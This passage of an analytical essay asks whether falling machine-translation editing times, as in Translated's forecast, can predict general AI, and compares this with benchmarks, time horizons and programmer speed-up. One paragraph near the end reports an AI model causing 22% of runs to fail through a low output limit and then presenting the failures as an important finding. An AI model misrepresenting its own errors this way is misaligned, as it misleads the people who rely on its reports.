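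If an old engine's drafts take 3 seconds per word to correct, a new engine's take 2, and a quarter of the translators switch each year, the average falls from 3 to 2.75, 2.5, 2.25 and then 2. This is a straight line over four years, even though neither engine improved. A forecaster who extended it would expect 1 second four years later, but the fall would stop once every translator had switched. Translated says that almost all of its translators came to prefer ModernMT quickly, so gradual switching probably explains less of the decline in later years.

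ModernMT says translators used machine translation only when it was useful, so the series covers only drafts that someone thought worth correcting. As the engines improved, translators may have tried them on harder texts, which would have slowed the fall in editing time. They may also have learned which texts to translate without the engines, which would have made editing time fall faster.

ModernMT learns from corrections. Once an editor has replaced "tap" with "valve" in a manual, the engine can use "valve" in later drafts. This saves editing time, but part of the knowledge came from the editor. Extending the trend therefore assumes that experts will keep supplying useful corrections, and that each new batch will improve the engine about as much as the last.

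Records from Dell suggest that the decline wasn't limited to Translated. Dell moved from a customised statistical engine to a general neural one and then to a customised neural one. Across nine languages, Kirchner's trend line rose from 1,050 words an hour in January 2018 to 1,300 in November 2019, so the time per word fell from 3.4 to 2.8 seconds. Results for individual languages were less consistent. In Korean texts that only had to be good enough, translators edited 48% less but became 7% slower.

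### An end point outside the series

Translated calculates its trend only from sentences that needed changes, but its goal of one second per word is the time it takes to check a translation that needs none.

If an engine translated 99% of sentences perfectly, and editors spent one second per word reading those and 2.5 seconds per word on the rest, the average for all sentences would be 1.015 seconds per word. The reported figure would still be 2.5, because it covers only edited sentences. The reported figure could fall to one second only if edits took almost no time beyond reading.

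Correction time could get close to that of a perfect draft if nearly all the edits were trivial. In Kirchner's German data, segments that translators opened but left unchanged averaged 7 words and took 8 seconds, or about 1.1 seconds per word. Segments with only minor changes, such as a comma or a capital letter, averaged 16 words and took 19 seconds, or about 1.2 seconds per word. The figure for unchanged segments gives some independent support to Translated's estimate of one second per word for a perfect draft.

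Translated's press release sets the trend's end point at the time it takes to correct a colleague's work, which may also need changes. Fischer and Läubli gave ten professional translators documents that mixed human and machine segments and told them that everything came from a machine.

| Translation from German into | Machine segments edited | Human segments edited |
|---|---|---|
| English | 25% | 13% |
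| French | 38% | 28% |
| Italian | 20% | 27% |

The Italian difference could be chance, but it is compatible with the engine having already caught up by this test in 2020. That engine had been trained on the insurer's own texts and terminology. The researchers counted edits without timing them, so the result doesn't show that editing time had reached parity.

To use a colleague's work as the benchmark, a company would have to time editors correcting it under the same rules. Suppose editors spend 1 second per word on the 80% of human sentences they leave unchanged and 3 seconds per word on the rest. The benchmark would then be 1.4 seconds per word for all sentences, or 3 for changed sentences only. Both are above one second, and the machine average of 2 seconds would already have beaten the higher one in 2022.

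### Three ways to extend the same figures

The calculations in this part are illustrations that use only the two rounded averages TNW reported, 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022. The company also has figures for the years between.

Editing time fell by 1.5 seconds over seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, it would reach one second near 2027 and zero near 2032. It can't reach zero because someone still has to read the draft. The company doesn't extend its trend line that far, but the decline must slow at some point, and it could start slowing before editing time reaches one second.

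A curve that levels off at 1 second can pass through the same two points:

Editing time = 1 + 2.5 × 0.4^(years since 2015 ÷ 7)

The average time starts 2.5 seconds above the 1-second minimum, and that gap shrinks by 60% every seven years. After twelve years, the average is still about 1.5 seconds.

A forecaster could also fit a straight line to words per hour instead of seconds per word. The two averages correspond to 1,029 and 1,800 words per hour, a gain of 110 each year. This line reaches 3,600 words per hour, or one second per word, around 2039.

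| Year | Straight line in seconds | Curve with a 1-second minimum | Straight line in words per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2017 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2027 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2032 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

*All figures are in seconds per word.*

Between 2015 and 2022 the three versions never differ by more than about 0.2 seconds. The company's yearly averages, which it describes as strikingly linear, might show which version is right. But small changes in which editors worked on which texts could easily move an average by 0.2 seconds, so even a close fit to the straight line would be weak evidence about the next decade.

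The date is also sensitive to small differences in the data. If the 2-second average belongs to January 2023, when TNW published it, rather than mid-2022, the straight line reaches one second in early 2028 instead of early 2027, which is closer to the article's "around five years".

Logrus Global, another language company, objected to the straight line soon after seeing it, in *The path to signularity is not linear*. It argues that each halving of an AI system's errors takes far more resources than the last, so editing time should fall more and more slowly and may never reach the end point. As evidence, it reports that after tuning, an engine with 4.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored only 0.60 on an automatic quality measure, against 0.49 for an engine with 7.6 million.

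This doesn't refute Translated, which already accepts that each gain takes more resources than the last and argues that resources have grown fast enough to keep up. A comparison of two engines can't show whether resources will keep growing, and an automatic score doesn't measure editing time. Logrus Global has a stronger argument when it says that many different curves fit the data, but that argument also undermines its own certainty that the right curve is one that slows down.

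The straight line predicts an average of 1.1 seconds for 2026, and the alternatives predict about 1.6. That gap is large enough to test, so a single average for this year, calculated under the original rules, would largely settle whether the straight line is right.

Most of Translated's more recent evidence doesn't measure correction effort. In an undated interview, Pulse 2.0's *Translated*, Trombetti expected that checking the next model's translations would take no more time than checking a person's, and said "We're almost there." But when Translated charts "progress toward language singularity", it uses errors per thousand words, which reviewers counted without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated the text. For the July launch of its Lara 3 model, it cited blind comparisons by professionals (Translated, 2026).

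These are good ways to judge quality, in some respects better than editing time, but they can't confirm a prediction about seconds per word. Another test by Translated suggests that an earlier version of Lara still left editors plenty to do. Lara translated 300 business sentences into nine languages, and three professionals judged each translation. In 65% of cases, at least two of the three considered the translation fit for professional use. Rival systems scored between 54% and 58%.

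### How to build a comparable series

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) measured progress in machine translation with more control. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, they compared the best systems from the 2007 and 2012 WMT competitions. Crowd workers rated translations from both years on the same 100-point scale, without seeing competing translations alongside them, so a change in the workers' standards couldn't be mistaken for progress.

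The texts were different in the two years, however, and one set might have been harder. The researchers had a single current system translate both sets and used its scores as a correction:

Progress = (best 2012 score − best 2007 score) + (current system's score on 2007 texts − its score on 2012 texts)

Suppose the best systems scored 50 in 2007 and 55 in 2012, while the current system scored 65 on the older texts and 60 on the newer ones. The newer texts were 5 points harder, so the real gain was 10 points instead of 5. Across seven language pairs, Graham and colleagues found an average gain of 10 points in five years. The correction could overstate progress if the current system had seen the older texts during training, because those texts would look too easy.

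Translated could apply the same idea to its archive by having a current engine translate samples of its jobs from 2015 and 2022, then asking the same editors to correct both. If the editors spent 1.6 seconds per word on the 2015 texts and 1.3 on the 2022 texts, easier texts might account for about 0.3 seconds of the original fall.

For a series that could support a forecast, a company would need to do the following:

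- Time every sentence, including unchanged ones, and require editors to open each sentence before approving it. Report the average with and without the slowest sentences.
- Keep a fixed set of source texts, hidden from the engines' training data, and save each year's drafts of them. Engines that learn from corrections should start each test from the same state.
- Have today's editors correct old drafts, new drafts and human translations in random order. Nobody should know where a draft came from or edit two versions of the same text.
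- Ask independent translators to count the errors in the drafts and in the finished texts, since editors may not find the same share of errors every year.
- State the uncertainty in the forecast, including the uncertainty about which curve to use.

Such a test would need far fewer than 2 billion edits. If editing times vary from sentence to sentence by about 2 seconds per word around their average, about 6,400 sentences from each version would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 seconds per word. At 20 words per sentence and 2 seconds per word, that is about 71 hours of editing per version. The company would have to spread the work over many editors, because differences between a few people could easily exceed 0.1 seconds per word.

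An even easier way to check the forecasting method would be to fit a line to the averages already collected for 2015 to 2019, predict the 2022 average and compare it with the actual figure. With the average falling by 0.21 seconds a year, an error of 0.2 seconds would put the forecast off by about a year after only three years. A forecast that reaches further ahead should allow for a larger error.

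## Whether correction effort indicates general capability

Even a perfectly comparable series of editing times would measure only how quickly machine translation was improving. Translated's forecast was about AI as a whole, so it also depends on translation being representative of everything else an AI system might do.

### What a translator has to know

Translators sometimes need knowledge of the world to choose a pronoun. In "The vase wouldn't fit in the box because it was too wide", "it" means the vase. If "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" means the box. A French translator has to choose between "il" for the vase and "elle" for the box, because the French noun for vase is masculine and the one for box is feminine. The translator has to know how objects fit inside one another, since no rule of grammar settles the choice.

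ModernMT concludes from the difficulty of such problems that progress in translation may also bring general AI closer. But even if perfect translation requires general intelligence, a system could get halfway to perfect translation by handling only the sentences that require the least understanding, and it may then be much less than halfway to general intelligence.

Editing time mostly reflects those easier sentences. Imagine 1,000 sentences of equal length, of which 20 depend on knowledge like that of the vase and take an extra 5 seconds per word to correct. An engine that learned to handle all 20 would lower the average by 0.1 seconds per word. An engine that learned only a client's preferred terms, saving 1 second per word in 300 sentences, would lower it by 0.3 seconds, three times as much.

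A task can draw on general ability without measuring it. Chess players use memory, planning and judgement, but IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. It had once been reasonable to think that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best players.

The engines behind Translated's trend were nearly as narrow, since they were built only to translate. Between 2015 and 2022, the time its translators spent editing the engines' drafts fell by about 43%, but even the last engine could not write a program or diagnose an illness. Translated could reply that the trend reflects the methods of the whole field, not the abilities of particular engines. That is a fair reading of Trombetti's remark that translation predicts what comes next in AI, but supporting it would require evidence from systems that can do more than translate.

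Such systems now exist, and general-purpose models such as Gemini lead translation competitions. This is good evidence that general progress improves translation. A forecaster who starts from translation has to infer general progress from better translation, and that inference is weaker because a company can also improve translation by collecting better glossaries and more corrections.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but the physicists warn against equating this with all-round research skill. A researcher must first choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, current agents choose problems poorly and are slow to change direction when one proves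 too hard. They haven't measured these weaknesses, which marking the calculations would not reveal.

### Whether translation scores track other scores

The obvious test is to score many AI models on translation and on other tasks, and see whether the models that translate best also do best on the other tasks. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, with 14 language models and nine benchmarks covering skills such as reading comprehension, reasoning and factual knowledge. But they scored the translations automatically and did not measure correction effort.

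Translation quality correlated strongly with results on the other benchmarks. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model treated as representative in the study, the median correlation was 0.91 using the best-performing translation score. Correlations were weaker for some tasks, with medians across all seven translation scores of 0.72 for mathematics and 0.62 for a test that included regional knowledge.

However, these correlations compare languages within one model. Phi-4 answers questions better in the languages it translates into well, but this doesn't show that a model that translates better than Phi-4 will also reason better. A model trained on a lot of French and little Swahili would probably do better at everything in French, and this alone would produce a high correlation.

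Some of the tests also overlap, because the reading passages came from one of the collections that the researchers used to test translation. In the commonsense test, the questions in other languages were machine translations, so garbled questions may have lowered the scores in languages that machines translate badly. A few correlations rest on only three languages. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation as a first check of where a model is likely to struggle, because it takes few resources, with direct tests to follow. The evidence is good enough to support using translation in this way.

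A broader argument holds that one underlying ability, or common factor, explains why some models do better than others on nearly every benchmark. In its simplest form:

Score on a task = weight × general ability + ability specific to that task

If all the scores are on a standard scale and the specific abilities are unrelated, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their weights on the common factor. With a weight of 0.9 for translation and 0.8 for programming, the correlation would be 0.72, and translation scores would account for only about half of the variation in programming scores (0.72², or 52%). Even a strong common factor would therefore be a reason to combine many benchmarks rather than keep only one.

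The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks in this way to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also gives separate scores for two kinds of task.

| Model | Overall index | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, so its overall lead doesn't show which model is the better programmer. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks it first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering.

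### Why models improve at everything together

Scores on nearly any two benchmarks will appear closely related over several years, because newer models are trained with more computing power, more data and better methods. The table gives invented scores for six models.

| Year | Model | Translation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 64 | 22 |
| 2 | C | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | D | 74 | 42 |
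| 3 | E | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | F | 84 | 62 |

Across all six models, the correlation between translation and mathematics scores is 0.89. But in each of the three years, the model that translates better is worse at mathematics, so translation scores would have misled anyone choosing between that year's models for mathematics. Children's heights and vocabularies are related in a similar way. Both increase with age, but you can't tell which eight-year-olds know the most words from their heights.

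A forecaster might not care which model is ahead in a given year, as long as the abilities keep rising together, but a past correlation can't show whether they will. Translation scores could level off at 90 because few errors remained, while mathematics went on improving for years. Developers could also find a way to improve translation that did nothing for mathematics.

### The same index, different work

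Professional work is a harder test because an employer needs the whole job done well. Epoch gives AI models tasks from its own office, such as planning research and designing graphics, and people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied in the first round, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

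By November, both companies had released new versions, which roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the office work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard. The tasks came from one employer, and the gap might have been smaller with other graders. Still, if a difference this large can fail to show up in an index built from many benchmarks, translation alone is unlikely to reveal it.

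The grades don't show how much work remains, either. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating a job, since it may have met the easier requirements first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone would have to notice the mistake, repeat the runs and rewrite the conclusions, which could take longer than fixing several cosmetic faults.

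Correction time would be useful here because it gives more weight to faults that take longer to fix. Correction times from many occupations would indicate general capability better than any figure from translation could. They would also need to be broken down by task, because an average across occupations could hide gaps in ability as easily as a benchmark index does. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines general AI as matching most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets that definition but is "jagged", with expert ability in many places and important gaps in others.

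### When little is left to correct

Editing time becomes less sensitive to progress as drafts improve, because an editor has to read even a flawless one. If reading takes 1 second per word and the rest of the time is proportional to the number of errors, halving the errors has the following effect:

| Editing time before | After halving the errors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 seconds per word | 2.25 | 36% |
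| 2 seconds per word | 1.5 | 25% |
| 1.2 seconds per word | 1.1 | 8% |

The draft improves by the same proportion each time, but the last improvement is much harder to detect. A company would need about 6,400 sentences from each engine to detect it, as in the test proposed earlier, but only about 40 to detect the fall from 3.5 to 2.25.

Correction time cannot distinguish between systems whose output needs no correction, because checking the output still takes some minimum time. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. If two systems both translate a washing-machine manual perfectly, their translations will take the same time to edit, even if only one of the systems could translate a treaty or a joke.

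The usual remedy is to switch to harder work. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Harder tasks make differences visible again, but the new results can't be joined with the old ones into one trend. For example, editing time might jump from 1.1 to 3 seconds per word if a translation company switched from manuals to treaties.

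In practice, correction time can fall below the minimum if people stop checking everything. An editor who has found no errors for weeks may start to skim at half a second per word. The average would then fall below Translated's goal of one second, but only because the editor trusted the engine more. That trust might be justified, but no one could confirm it from the times alone.

### When the AI is right and the expert is wrong

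All measures of correction effort assume that the corrector knows better than the AI. Chandra and colleagues found that this assumption can fail even with leading specialists. They first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but when they rechecked them with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

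The expert's errors limit how high an AI can appear to score. If an AI gets 2 answers out of 100 wrong and the expert's answer key is wrong on 6 others, they disagree on 8, and the AI appears to be right 92% of the time when it is actually right 98% of the time. Six of the 8 disagreements come from the expert's mistakes, so even a perfect AI would score only 94%.

In ordinary editing, a translator may wrongly replace a correct legal term without anyone ever noticing. The change makes the text worse, but the software records it as a correction the draft needed. This may already happen fairly often, since AI can be a better editor than a person, as Gemini was in the study by Liu and colleagues.

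A more capable AI may even take longer to correct. An expert can often see within minutes where a weak system's calculation went wrong. If a strong system gets an unexpected answer, the expert may have to spend a day redoing the calculation, only to find that the answer was right. Correction time would then rise because the AI had improved, whereas Translated's argument requires it to fall.

Physicists can settle such a disagreement by redoing the calculation, but translators often can't settle theirs, because two people may defend different wordings indefinitely. To keep the measure meaningful, a company would need to have independent judges compare the draft with the corrected version without knowing which was which, and count a change as a correction only if the judges preferred it. This would work only as long as the judges could recognise the better version.

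### Time horizons and faster programmers

Forecasters of general AI now mostly rely on measures other than correction effort. METR's time horizon, for example, is based on how long tasks take a skilled person working without the AI. If an AI completes 70% of the tasks that take people one hour, 50% of those that take two hours and 30% of those that take four, its 50% time horizon is two hours. The measure doesn't count how long the AI's output takes to fix, so two systems could have the same horizon even if one system's failures took ten minutes to repair and the other's were useless.

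In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, began to give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading AI companies. The group forecasts when AI will be so good at programming that such a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It had previously based this forecast on time horizons, but it was unclear what horizon would correspond to that level of ability. Translated's forecast has a similar problem, because no particular editing time corresponds to general AI.

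The simplest version of the new method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

Speed-up = time without AI ÷ time with AI

Months to target = months per doubling × log₂[(target speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)]

One of the group's forecasters estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubled every five months, and that the target was a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. But the starting point was uncertain. METR's second trial suggested a speed-up of at most about 1.2 before allowing for the people and tasks it had missed, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives 33 months from a starting speed-up of 1.2 and 13 months from 4.

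Speed-up covers the whole job instead of just the correction, but it is no easier to measure. METR's first trial showed that programmers' estimates of their speed-up are unreliable. A proper comparison requires people to do some of their work without AI. The table shows which problems with correction time also affect the two forecasting measures.

| Problem with correction time | Time horizon | Programmer speed-up |
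|---|---|---|
| Some people work faster than others | Yes, so a task's length depends on who did it | Yes, and fast workers may gain less |
| The AI's draft influences the person | No, because the person works without it | Yes |
| Nobody notices some errors | Yes, if the tests miss them | Yes, so work seems finished too soon |
| The mix of tasks changes | Less so with a fixed set, but better AI needs longer tasks | Yes, especially if people choose what to time |
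| People get used to the tools | Hardly | Yes |
| Checking takes a minimum time | No | Yes, for as long as people check the work |

Time horizon avoids more of these problems because researchers time people on the tasks separately from the AI's attempts. It also has a ceiling, reached when AI can do every task in the set. Researchers can raise it by adding longer tasks, but they have to pay people to complete them, which becomes expensive once a task takes weeks. Like a measure based on translation, a horizon measured on programming tasks may not apply to other kinds of work.

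### What correction effort can add to a forecast

Correction effort can help forecast how much AI will speed up work, because checking time limits the gain, as it did in GDPval. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, a 20-fold speed-up would leave five minutes for instructions, waiting and checking combined. That would require people to check much faster, check much less or leave the checking to another AI. Records of checking time could show whether this is starting to happen.

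Measurements of correction effort could also show how much of the total cost comes from the AI and how much from human checking. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the 50 physics problems cost $116 in total, or about $2.33 each. If a physicist who is paid $100 an hour spent an hour checking each answer, checking would cost about 43 times as much as the AI. Halving the checking time would then save $50 per problem, compared with just over $1 from halving the price of the AI.

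The pace of adoption depends on the same costs. An employer saves money by using AI on a task if:

Cost of the AI + cost of checking and correcting < cost of doing the task without AI

For example, a worker paid $60 an hour might need an hour to do a task alone and 40 minutes to correct an AI's version. If the AI costs $25 per attempt, the total is $65, so the employer is better off without it. If correction time falls to 30 minutes, the total is $55 and the AI is worth using. The AI's price can matter as much as the correction time. Kan and colleagues observe that for many tasks the most expensive models are already not worth paying for.

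Adoption can therefore rise suddenly after a small improvement in the AI, or stall while the AI improves greatly at work that still takes too long to check. A forecaster who knew the correction times for many kinds of task, and how long each takes without AI, could estimate which tasks are close to the point where employers would switch. Translation companies have collected correction times for years, but they would also need current times for translators working without a draft.
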